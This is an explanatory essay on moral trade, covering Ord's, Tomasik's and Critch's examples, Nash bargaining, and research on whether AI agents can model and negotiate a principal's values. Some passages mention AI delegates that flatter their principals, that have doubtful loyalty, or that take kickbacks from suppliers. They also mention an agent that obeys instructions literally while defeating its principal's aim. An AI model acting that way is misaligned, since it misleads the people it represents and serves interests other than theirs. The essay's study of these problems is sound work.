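# Moral trade between AI agents that serve people with different ethical views

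## What a moral trade is and what an AI agent would do in one

A moral trade is an exchange that people can make because they disagree about ethics. Each side concedes where it cares less, so both think the outcome is better by their own standards. Friends and politicians already make a few such trades. A recent proposal is to have AI agents make them. AI agents are programs that act on someone's behalf with a good deal of independence, and they could learn what that person values and easily bargain with other people's agents.

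The philosopher Toby Ord gives the standard example in *Moral Trade* (2015). Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He eats meat most of the time because it is a bit more convenient, and as a contractualist (roughly, someone who thinks morality rests on what people could agree to among themselves) he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty and he will stop eating meat. Either can call off the deal at any time, and they check in with each other once a year.

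Paul wouldn't give up meat for the animals' sake, but he will do it to send several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and he already likes plenty of vegetarian dishes. Victoria cares about poverty and used to give about $100 a year, but she wouldn't give 1 percent of her income for that cause alone. She agrees to give that much because Paul will become a vegetarian like her, which she reckons roughly doubles the good she does for animals.

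Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Suppose the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign. Even if they hold quite different moral views and both think the swap makes the world better, Ord doesn't count it, because the swap was possible only because one charity needed a car and the other a website. A rough test is whether the two parties would still have a reason to trade if they held the same moral view. The directors would, but if Paul shared Victoria's view of animals, he would already have given up meat and she would have nothing to trade for.

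In Ord's account, two people who hold the same ethical theory can still make a moral trade if the theory gives them different aims. For example, Mary and Susan both believe that one should put one's own family first, so Mary aims to help her family and Susan aims to help hers. Ord excludes bargains within a single person, such as when Alex wants to fly from Boston to Paris, worries about the carbon, and decides to go and pay to offset twice the emissions.

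Ord calls a moral trade pure when both parties see the result as morally better, and mixed in all other cases. Victoria and Paul's deal is pure, even though she gives up some money and he gives up some convenience. If she instead paid a stranger who was already undecided about eating meat to give it up, the trade would be mixed, because she would get a moral gain and he would get cash. Mixed trades are probably easier to find, since only one party needs to have a moral stake.

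Rebecca and Christopher, two coworkers in another of Ord's cases, want opposite things, unlike Victoria and Paul. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity to fight a bill in Congress, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will roughly cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, and would rather see it get $2,000 than see $1,000 go to each side, so they send the money to Oxfam instead.

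The two planned donations don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he and Rebecca could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he would still give $9,000 to gun control. They also don't have to agree about whose campaign is more effective. Suppose each thinks a dollar does twice as much for their own side as for the other. Rebecca would then expect the two $1,000 gifts to have the same net effect as $500 given to her campaign unopposed. The trade sends $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so she should accept if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign. That threshold is higher if she thinks Christopher's gift would achieve less, but it never exceeds a half, because even if his $1,000 would achieve nothing, the trade turns her $1,000 into $2,000 for Oxfam.

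In practice, opposing campaigns don't cancel out completely. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, wondered why nobody had organised such swaps. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he points out that Planned Parenthood provides services as well as lobbying, so a gift to its opponents doesn't fully offset a gift to it. He also passes on the suggestion that donors may give partly to show which side they are on, which a donation to Oxfam doesn't do. Ord grants that opposing campaigns have some effects both sides welcome, such as a better-informed public, but he expects these to be small compared with what the donors are paying for.

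A few people have tried to arrange moral trades. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge offered to match Republican donations against Democratic ones and send the matched money to charity. It closed before anyone could trade, presumably because of unresolved legal questions about political donations. A newer nonprofit, DuelGood, pairs gifts to opposed political causes and sends them to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its founders asked for criticism in a forum post titled *seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations*. The first commenter objected that some users would have given to GiveWell anyway, and the founders had no full answer.

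### Persuasion, alliances and votes

Paul still thinks that animals don't matter. A campaigner would try to change his mind, whereas Victoria changes only what he eats. Tomasik thinks that persuasion can benefit both sides too, as long as the listener is glad to hear the argument. But some people want to keep the values they have, and for them a successful conversion is a loss. A trade doesn't ask that of anyone, at least not directly. (Ord does suggest, following Aristotle, that someone who acts compassionately for long enough under a deal may become more compassionate.)

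How much moral trade matters depends on whether people would eventually agree anyway, given enough time and good advice. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt they would. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, they argue that people who start from different moral intuitions and reflect in different ways could end up further apart, even with superintelligent advisers and no factual mistakes. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade.

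Moral trade also differs from an alliance. A utilitarian and a Hindu might campaign together for vegetarianism, one to reduce suffering and the other for religious reasons. John Rawls called this instrumental agreement a modus vivendi, and contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, where the parties cooperate "for the right reasons". In both arrangements the parties want the same thing done. Victoria and Paul don't need a shared goal, because each does something that only the other particularly wanted.

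Unlike a trade, a vote on meat would count Victoria and Paul equally, however much each of them cared. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could ban something they have little use for, even if a minority values it enormously. With trade, the minority could offer the majority something in return for allowing it. In practice, voting and trade mix. Ord's most familiar example of moral trade is a senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in exchange for the one policy she cares about most.

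AI agents could trade or vote on people's behalf, and it isn't obvious which procedure suits moral questions. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines personal agents that do both. They would settle commercial matters such as delivery routes by willingness to pay, and "community values like neighborhood character" by equal votes. Moral convictions seem more like community values. But later in the essay, Krier has homeowners' agents name the price at which the homeowners would accept an ugly building on their street, so he doesn't separate the two very strictly.

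### The agent and its principal

Suppose now that Rebecca and Christopher have never met, and that each has an AI agent. In law and economics, an agent's principal is the person or group it acts for. Rebecca instructs her agent to spend $1,000 defending gun rights, and Christopher instructs his to spend the same amount opposing them.

The two agents can fight, which here means that each sends the money to its own campaign. One can defer to the other, perhaps because a law or a majority decision requires it, and then the deferring agent's principal gets nothing she wanted. Or they can trade. Each principal measures her gain from the default, which is what would happen without an agreement. For Rebecca and Christopher, the default is the fight. The agents could also argue the matter out and report back, which is closer to persuasion than to trade. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating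 Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes a system like this, in which each person's agent learns her views, deliberates for her, and returns to her for revision.

Krier calls the personal agent a "fiduciary extension" of its principal, but he thinks it should advocate for her only within the limits set first by the law and then by the terms of the company that provides it. If her views are radical, her agent might not pursue some of them at all.

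An AI agent may also fail to serve its principal. The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies three problems from the law of human agents to AI. The agent knows things the principal doesn't, it has discretion, and its loyalty may be in doubt. All three would arise for Victoria. She would see little of what her agent learned while bargaining, she would have let it judge what a year without meat is worth, and the company running it might have its own interests. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at enormous speed and scale.

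In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, a bill that would impose duties of care and loyalty and, Forkast reports, forbid agents to secretly favour suppliers in return for kickbacks. It is fairly clear what loyalty would mean in shopping, but less clear in Victoria's case. Suppose her agent spends her 1 percent on a stranger who gives up beef and eats chicken instead. Because chickens are smaller, he now eats more animals than before. Victoria would probably be horrified, even though the agent followed her instructions exactly.

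Victoria's agent would first need a good value model, meaning an account of what she cares about, how much, and what she would refuse. It would also need a mandate, which sets out what it may concede or accept without asking her again. Then it would have to find somebody like Paul, who cares a great deal about poverty and very little about meat, which would be hard because most people don't make such views public. The two agents would have to agree whether Victoria gives 1 percent or 2, whether Paul gives up all meat or only some, and whether the deal lasts a year or indefinitely. Afterwards Victoria's agent would have to check that Paul was keeping to the deal (Ord calls confidence on this point factual trust), and there would have to be a penalty if he wasn't, such as the loss of a deposit.

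Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes much the same sequence for deals in general. A delegate asks its principal about her preferences, negotiates with other delegates through a neutral mediator, and brings her a proposal. Other systems find counterparties, monitor compliance and settle disputes. Forethought says that high-stakes negotiation would need better security than anyone can now provide, and that nobody has solved the problem of making a delegate serve its principal's real interests instead of flattering her. Alex Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, is more optimistic and foresees agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify for people in the digital and physical worlds.

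AI agents already bargain on people's behalf. The Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* describes a gathering called Edge Esmeralda, where five hundred people each have an AI agent that proposes meetups, finds matches and strikes small bargains. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites experiments in which people customised an agent, often by writing it a prompt, and then let it negotiate for them. These cases are decent evidence that people will delegate a bargain and that agents can carry one out, but much weaker evidence that an agent can tell which concessions its principal could accept on a matter of conscience.

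### Where the proposal came from

Ord had part of the idea by 2008, when he remarked that it was inefficient to have charities for and against gun control, or for and against abortion. He suggested that opposing charities redirect some of the funds that cancel out to a cause both sides support. Tomasik quoted the remark in a 2013 essay, where he imagined a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. The two camps are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on everything. In Tomasik's illustrative numbers, if both camps are equally likely to win, each can expect 50 points out of a possible 100. But the ecologists care more about big, majestic animals than about termites, so if the welfarists agreed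 to spare what the ecologists love most, both camps might each be guaranteed about 60 points.

AI is the prize in Tomasik's story, and Ord's 2015 paper, which defined moral trade and set out some economic theory, isn't about AI. Ord noted that there is "strikingly little trade" based on moral differences and almost no mechanism for it, and he imagined websites and perhaps a special currency to support it.

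In August 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggested that superintelligent AI could negotiate trades and make contracts iron-clad. They suggested that an enormous number of superintelligent delegates, with abundant time to look for deals, would notice far more possible trades and make them at very small cost relative to the gains. They give this idea only a few sentences in a long essay, and they are discussing a world with AI well beyond human ability. Krier argues in more detail that agents could cut the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements, though he focuses more on problems such as diesel fumes and noisy neighbours than on ethical differences.

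Easier bargaining would certainly help with the search, but Ord thought the major practical obstacle was trust. Part of that is counterfactual trust, which here means Victoria's confidence that Paul wasn't about to give up meat anyway. Paul may not know himself whether he was, and it is hard to see how a faster negotiator would find out.

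## Where the gains come from and how they are divided

Trust matters only if there is a deal that both sides would want, so we assume for now that every agent is honest and knows exactly what its principal values. Ord adapts a simple model from economics to show when such a deal exists. Each option the two parties have, whether they act separately or together, gets two scores, one for how good a choice it is on each party's moral view. These scores place the option on a graph, with one party's score on the vertical axis and the other's on the horizontal.

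We can rule out any option if another is better on one view and at least as good on the other. The remaining options are Pareto optimal, meaning neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Nobody has to trade, so we can also rule out options that either party likes less than the default. If any remaining point is above and to the right of the default, both parties can gain from a deal.

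For Rebecca and Christopher, most of the points run from the top left of the graph to the bottom right, because whatever helps the gun-rights campaign hurts the gun-control campaign. The point for sending $2,000 to Oxfam lies off that line, and they both rate it above funding the opposing campaigns. For people whose views mostly agree, the points run from bottom left to top right.

The model requires little numerical information. To rule out options, each party only has to rank them. The size of the differences between options matters only when gambles or payments are involved, and each party's choice of zero point and unit never matters. Even so, some moral theories hold that certain options can't be compared, and some people have values they won't trade at any exchange rate.

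### Lotteries and side payments

Sometimes no available option is better for both parties than the default. Ord imagines two people with a free Sunday afternoon, each about to work alone on a project they consider morally important. They would get much more done by working together on either project, but each thinks the other's project is so much less valuable that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone.

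Suppose a woman cleans up a river and a man tutors children, and working alone is worth 4 to each of them. Cleaning the river together is worth 10 to her and 3 to him, while tutoring together is worth 3 to her and 10 to him. Either joint project would leave one of them worse off than working alone.

If they face the same choice every week, they can alternate, and each will average 6.5. If the chance comes only once, they can flip a coin and both work on the winner's project, which also gives each an expected value of 6.5. A biased coin can work too, since both expect more than 4 as long as the chance of choosing the river is between one in seven and six in seven.

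They could also use a side payment. Ord keeps the trade purely moral by having one person redirect some of her charitable donations to a charity the other prefers. Suppose that redirecting $100 is a loss of 1 for the river-cleaner and a gain of 2 for the tutor. If they both clean the river and she redirects $200, she ends up with 8 and he ends up with 7. A lottery that left her with 8 would leave him with 5. Ord expects side payments to do better than lotteries in cases like this, unless the value of the donations changes sharply with the amount. An AI agent could arrange such a payment only if its mandate covered its principal's donations as well as how she spends her Sundays, so a narrow mandate may keep agents from finding deals that both principals would like.

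### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about two policies, and one of them will get their way on each. Winning the first is worth 8 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and winning the second is worth 2 to Ana and 8 to Ben. Losing is worth nothing to either.

| First policy goes to | Second policy goes to | Ana's score | Ben's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Ana | 10 | 0 |
| Ana | Ben | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | Ana | 2 | 2 |
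| Ben | Ben | 0 | 10 |

If they don't make a deal, a coin flip will settle each policy. Ana then has an even chance of winning the policy worth 8 to her and an even chance of winning the one worth 2, so she expects 5, and so does Ben. If they agree that Ana gets the first policy and Ben gets the second, each gets 8.

Ana and Ben both gain, even though they want opposite things on both policies, because they care about the two policies in different proportions. If Ben, like Ana, valued the first policy at 8 and the second at 2, he would always get 10 minus whatever Ana got, so no deal could give both of them more than 5.

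In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Pelc (2025) uses the term "pet issues" for the issues people care about far more than any others. His example is a vegetarian who doesn't mind what software she uses and an open-source advocate who doesn't mind what he eats. She gives up proprietary software for a year, and in return he gives up meat. Pelc compares this to comparative advantage in ordinary trade, where countries do best by making what costs them least to make. The vegetarian can easily give up proprietary software because switching programs goes against nothing she believes.

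People can also trade when they share a value but give it different weights. Norway and Brazil may both want to preserve the Amazon, but Brazil is poorer and needs the land more, so Norway pays and Brazil leaves more of the forest standing. In an early deal like this in 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas. Pelc counts more than 140 such debt-for-nature swaps since. In theory, the two sides keep trading until another hectare of forest is worth the same to both, relative to the other things they want.

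### Dividing the gain

Now suppose Ana is stronger, perhaps because her party has more seats, so that without a deal she would win each policy with probability 0.8. She then expects 8 by default and Ben expects 2. The simple swap also gives Ana 8, so she has no reason to accept it.

Ben can still offer her something better. Ana takes the first policy for certain, and they draw lots for the second, which Ben gets with probability q. Ana then expects 10 − 2q and Ben expects 8q. Ben gains if q is above 0.25, and Ana gains if it is below 1. Within that range, Ana prefers a low q and Ben a high one. Tomasik points out that any division in such a range is stable once the parties have settled on it, because a party that holds out for more loses the deal and falls back to the default, so the agents can't use stability to choose between divisions.

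The usual answer in economics is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. Take each party's gain over the default, multiply the two gains, and choose the option with the largest product:

(Ana's score − Ana's default) × (Ben's score − Ben's default)

In this example, the product of their gains is (2 − 2q) × (8q − 2). It is 1.44 at q = 0.4 and 1.04 at q = 0.9, and it peaks at 2.25 when q = 0.625. At that peak, Ana gets the first policy and a 37.5 percent chance of the second, for an expected value of 8.75, while Ben's expected value is 5. This q is halfway between 0.25, the lowest Ben would accept, and 1, at which Ana would walk away, so each of them gets half of the largest gain they could have hoped for.

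Ana gains 0.75 and Ben gains 3, but we can't conclude that Ben did four times as well, because the scores only record how much each of them cares about one policy compared with the other. Ana could have written 80 and 20 instead of 8 and 2 with the same convictions, and her gain would then be 7.5, more than twice Ben's. Their moral views give us no reason to prefer one way of writing her scores over the other when comparing her gain with his.

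The Nash solution avoids this problem. If all of Ana's scores are multiplied by ten, so is every product, so the largest product is still at q = 0.625. Subtracting the default's score also removes any effect of where she put zero.

If an agent chose the deal with the highest total score, the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. With the original numbers, the total is highest when Ben gets the second policy outright and Ana gains nothing. If Ana's scores are multiplied by ten, the total is highest when Ben gets the smallest chance of that policy he'll accept. An agent could therefore win the whole surplus by reporting larger scores.

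Ord runs into the same difficulty when he asks how large the gains from moral trade could be for the world as a whole. If every moral theory judged the outcome 10 percent better with trade, we could report that figure. But the theories would surely give different percentages, and it isn't clear whether to weight them by how popular they are or by how likely they are to be true. Even if we settled the weights, we couldn't simply average the percentages, because each is a percentage of a different starting amount. Many theories would also reject the idea of measuring moral improvement.

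Some evidence suggests that people like compromises that maximize the product of each group's gains. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the best compromise among three health policies affecting three equal-sized groups. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has a much larger product. When the sum and the product favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

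I wouldn't lean on this too heavily as support for the Nash solution in moral trades.

The participants judged the compromises as outsiders, and every group's gain was in the same units, so they didn't have to compare gains across moral views. When Moore and colleagues drew the outcomes at random, the two rules conflicted in only about 17 percent of scenarios. The language models in the study, including GPT-4, judged the compromises differently from the human participants. Those models are old, but the result is a reason for principals to choose the rule themselves instead of letting their agents decide what is fair.

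### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik applies the Nash solution to his two camps racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. Both camps can get more than the 50 points that each expects from an even race, because each loses little by making its first concessions.

In Tomasik's illustration, the ecologists' score is 100 − w²/100, where w is the welfarists' score. If the welfarists get 20, the ecologists still get 96. If the welfarists get 60, the ecologists get 64. When each side is equally likely to win the race, the Nash solution on this curve gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

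Tomasik then supposes that the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. The defaults become 80 and 20, and the Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists gain 14 points and the ecologists gain 8, but the ecologists still get most of what they want. Tomasik doesn't think this is fair, but he sees no way to avoid it, because a bargain gives more to whichever camp would have done better without one. Each camp therefore has a reason to fight over the default.

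It also gives a growing movement a reason to wait. Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals has room to grow, so he wouldn't settle early for small concessions. The gains are even harder to divide among three or more camps. Some camps may make a separate deal, and Tomasik lists three ways to extend the theory to many parties, which can give different answers.

### When the principals disagree about facts

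Ana and Ben agree about the odds, but many people who disagree about ethics also disagree about what will happen, and that changes which bargains are good. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Critch (2017) considers two principals who share one machine. They might agree on a weight for each of them and have the machine maximise the weighted sum of their utilities, as the economist John Harsanyi recommended. Critch proves that with fixed weights they can miss agreements that both would prefer.

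In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90 percent sure the robot's sensors will show a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure they will show a green one. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the color. The robot would not follow this policy if it gave Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights, whatever those weights were.

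Critch's theorem describes every policy that is Pareto optimal for such a pair. At each step, the machine must choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w is a principal's starting weight, and P is the probability that her beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given what it did. E is her own estimate of how well the action serves her. As observations come in, P shrinks faster for whoever predicted them worse, so the machine gives more and more priority to the other principal. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and the robot gives her the cake. When two principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough.

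This is a strange thing to agree to in a moral disagreement. Suppose Victoria and Paul shared such an agent, and Victoria turned out to be worse than Paul at predicting what the agent would observe. The agent would give less weight to animals from then on, although nobody had learned anything about whether animals matter. Critch admits that the result is a little counterintuitive, but principals who refuse to let the weights shift turn down bets that both of them want to make.

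The gain is also less solid than Ana and Ben's, because Alice and Bob both expect 27 only because each is confident that the other is wrong. An onlooker who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give them 15 each, which is worse than halving the cake. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but in real life Alice might do better to ask Bob why he expects green.

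The theorem doesn't determine the principals' initial weights. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto optimal, so the principals still have to bargain over the weights, based partly on what each could get alone. They may be tempted to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal, a problem Critch leaves open.

### When the gains are large

How much two parties can gain from trade depends a good deal on how they value additional resources. On a linear view, each further unit is worth as much as the last, so a second galaxy full of happy people is as good as the first. Someone with a satiable view needs only a limited amount to be nearly satisfied. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, with perhaps a few backups. Her chance of winning a race to control the whole future is tiny, but a compromise could give her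 nearly everything she wants while taking almost nothing from anyone else.

The Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes the extreme case. Most people have fairly ordinary moral views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards. This could work even if one group were much smaller than the other. But it requires the majority not to mind very much what the utilitarians do with the other galaxies, and people with ordinary moral views might well mind.

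People can become harder to satisfy as they get richer. Forethought considers people who have some wants that a modest amount of resources would meet and others that grow with whatever they have. If they bargained today, they might get most of what they want by meeting the first kind. Once they were very rich, they would already have met those wants and would have only the unlimited ones left to bargain over. The Nash solution could then divide the gains very differently, even though nobody's values had changed.

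A few ethical views make compromise unattractive, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. He imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To her, an even chance of getting all the matter in reach is worth twice as much as getting half of it for certain, so she would rather gamble than share. She might still agree to a coin toss if fighting would use up a lot of resources.

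### Two linear views and hybrid goods

Suppose one party wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and both views are linear, meaning that twice as many is twice as good. If they fight, the paperclip side has a two-thirds chance of winning everything. It values that chance exactly as much as a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources, so if paperclips and staples require the same metal, the only gain from dividing it is what the two sides save by not fighting. They can gain more if they need different things. In another of Tomasik's cases, the paperclip makers want planets for their iron and their rivals want stars to power simulations of happy lives, so they can trade planets for stars.

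They can also gain from a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves two or more views at once. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they might build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. A hybrid can also change how resources are divided. Tomasik notes that if the staple makers know how to fit paperclips inside staples, they can offer to do so in return for more than their third of the resources.

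There is a limit to what hybrids can do for linear views. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes two people with a galaxy each, one who values pleasure and one who values freedom. Without a trade, each gets the full value of one galaxy. With a nearly perfect hybrid, each gets 99.999 percent of the possible value from both galaxies, which is still only about twice as much. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred people with equal resources would need one good that was nearly the best possible on all hundred views, and there probably isn't one. (Goods that everyone values a little are a different matter, because a large group can pay for them together.)

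The twofold limit assumes equal shares. If the person who values freedom owned a tenth of the resources, a perfect hybrid could multiply what she gets by ten, while the other person would gain about 11 percent. Small minorities with linear views therefore have the most to gain from hybrids, at least in proportion to what they start with.

Forethought doubts that most pairs of linear views have a good hybrid. As people optimize harder for what they value, the best arrangement for each becomes more specific, and one that suits both becomes harder to find. Few people today hold linear views about the whole cosmos, but more might after long reflection, or once they were so rich that their limited wants no longer mattered much.

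### Similar views and small gains

Two people with similar views may have less to offer each other than two people with very different ones. In Forethought's example, two people both think worship is the most important thing in the world, but they worship different gods. They want the same time, buildings and congregations, and neither thinks anyone can worship both gods at once. Either of them could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist, who doesn't care which god people worship and wants them to leave the forest alone.

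In Pelc's best case, everyone has a different pet issue and is indifferent to everyone else's. If bargaining took no time, effort or money, each could adopt all the others' causes in exchange for their support, and everyone would do as well as if they had all agreed from the start. Even then, Pelc argues, they would have no reason to welcome their disagreements. Someone who likes raspberries is glad that her neighbour prefers blueberries, because it leaves more raspberries for her. But a vegetarian who gives her neighbour something in exchange for not eating meat would still rather he had agreed with her and given it up without anything in return.

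Political polarisation moves people away from this best case. When views on religion, climate and vaccines all line up with party, Democrats and Republicans run out of issues that matter to only one side. They also have fewer neutral causes to fund in place of their opposing campaigns. Pelc looked for such causes in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, and found that the views least tied to party concerned nature conservation and the health and welfare of people and animals.

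## How an agent learns what its principal would give up

Ana's agent could find a good swap because it knew that the first policy was worth 8 to her and the second was worth 2. Real people don't have such numbers in mind, so an agent has to work them out from what its principal says and does.

Victoria's agent has to know her priorities, which put animals first and global poverty some way behind. It also needs her rates of exchange, such as how many months a stranger would have to give up meat for her to give another $100 to fight poverty. This rate will probably change as she gives more, so the agent needs more than one number. Finally, it has to know which trades she would refuse on any terms. She might refuse to eat meat even if ten other people offered to become vegetarians in return. If her agent records that refusal as a very high rate of exchange, it may eventually find somebody who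 will meet that rate, and agree to a trade she would refuse.

Victoria's reasons matter as well. She orders the same lunch whether she avoids meat for the animals' sake or for her health, but a stranger's vegetarianism is worth something to her only in the first case. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize any model that only ranks a person's options, because a ranking leaves out why she chose as she did. They also want a value model to separate changes of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from those that come from pressure or manipulation. To do that, the agent needs some idea of how her convictions are likely to develop.

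### Interviews, past choices, principles and questions

An interview can bring out reasons and refusals that a person's behaviour doesn't show, but it can also leave her trusting the agent more than she should. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in Britain help build agents to represent them on household energy. Each filled in a survey, read the description that a language model wrote from it, and corrected the description in an interview. Most came to think that their agents represented them well. Fell then put the same five scenarios to the people and the agents separately. Agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's. Fell calls this kind of participation an "overtrust engine". The sample was small, but the same thing could easily happen with ethics, because few people have settled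 views on wild-animal suffering, just as few have settled views on energy tariffs.

Past choices are plentiful, but as Edelman and colleagues point out, they mix a person's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Paul's shopping receipts would show that he eats meat most days. He does so mainly because it is a bit more convenient, but an agent that learned only from the receipts might conclude that he would want a large sum to stop, and so miss the trade with Victoria. Hardly anyone has made a moral trade before, so most people's records also contain few examples of the exchange rates the agent needs.

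Victoria could write her principles down instead, but principles rarely conflict until acting on them means giving something up. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 deliberations in which AI agents represented simulated people and drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. The groups agreed at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. Disagreement was more persistent when the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Victoria's agent would probably learn more by asking her to split $1,000 among five causes than by reading her written principles.

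The agent can also ask her when a real offer arrives. This avoids a good deal of guesswork, but if it asks about every offer it saves her little work, and she may start approving offers without reading them. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat the choice as a matter of cost. An AI system could consult the people affected, simulate the bargain they would strike, or apply a ready-made rule. They suggest that it pick the method with the highest expected value of

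(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method)

Asking Victoria a question is worthwhile if the agent expects her answer to improve the deal by more than the trouble of answering. The deal is measured by the product of the two people's gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution. Rescaling Ana's scores changes this product but not the figure for Victoria's trouble, so somebody has to set the units before comparing them.

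An agent also has to know which comparisons to ask about, and Edelman and colleagues note that the possibilities are endless. To find out whether someone values integrity, it might ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, but it would have to understand integrity to think of that question. The researchers favour structured models that record values along with their justifications, but admit that these are still mostly theoretical.

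### How well models predict one person

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents scored 85 percent at reproducing people's answers to the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is relative to how well the participants matched their own original answers when they answered the same questions two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 percent of her answers, an agent with that score matches 68 percent of her original answers. Agents given only demographic facts scored about 70 percent on the same measure.

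*Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides a public dataset for the same kind of work, in which over 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that simulated "twins" built from this dataset are about 72 percent accurate, which is 88 percent of the consistency people show when they answer the same questions twice.

Such figures can be misleadingly high, depending on how accuracy is measured. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compared people with their twins in 19 preregistered studies, measures accuracy by how far the twin's answer is from the person's, as a share of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a twin that always picked the middle would score 70 percent without using any information about the person. It would be useless for moral trade, which depends on how people differ from one another. The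 study also reports the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which would reveal this failure.

Moral judgements about particular cases look harder to predict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested language models on the decisions of 132 people, who each made 40 choices between patients who needed a kidney. Given 20 of a person's choices, the models predicted the other 20 with 51 to 64 percent accuracy, which for some models was barely better than guessing. The 20 examples made little difference to their accuracy. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was 82 percent accurate. When flipping a coin was also an option, the language models scored between 43 and 54 percent and the network scored 76 percent.

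Twenty choices therefore contained plenty of information about each person, but the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly failed to use it. Those models are old now, and a current agent could fit the small network itself. That would work for the kidney choices, which all involve the same few facts about the patients. Victoria's offers will vary more, since one might concern beef and the next a forest.

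Close calls are a further difficulty, because an agent's predictions of what its principal would accept are probably least reliable there. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' verdicts on a dilemma can change when the story shifts to another point of view, or when the model has to give its verdict and explanation in a different order, and that these changes are concentrated in borderline cases. Hard bargaining tends to produce such cases because it pushes one principal towards the worst deal she would accept.

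Models have done better on policy choices. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of proposals from the 2022 presidential campaign. After training on half of the people, the best model predicted 77 percent of the other half's choices, and three others predicted about 70 percent. In most comparisons the models beat the rule that people on the left always pick Lula's proposals and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's. The models were also right 65 to 77 percent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't predict a choice.

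But these models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for graduates than for people without a degree. They also based their predictions for the test group only on politics, age, schooling and similar facts, so they were predicting what that sort of person chooses. They would predict much the same choices for a Lula voter who cares unusually strongly about river fishing as for any other Lula voter, even though that concern is what she could trade on.

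### Agents that stand in for people

A representative doesn't have to get every answer right, as long as its principal ends up with an equally good outcome. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of a representative on this idea. For example, Victoria's agent doesn't need to copy her phrasing if it doesn't affect the deal.

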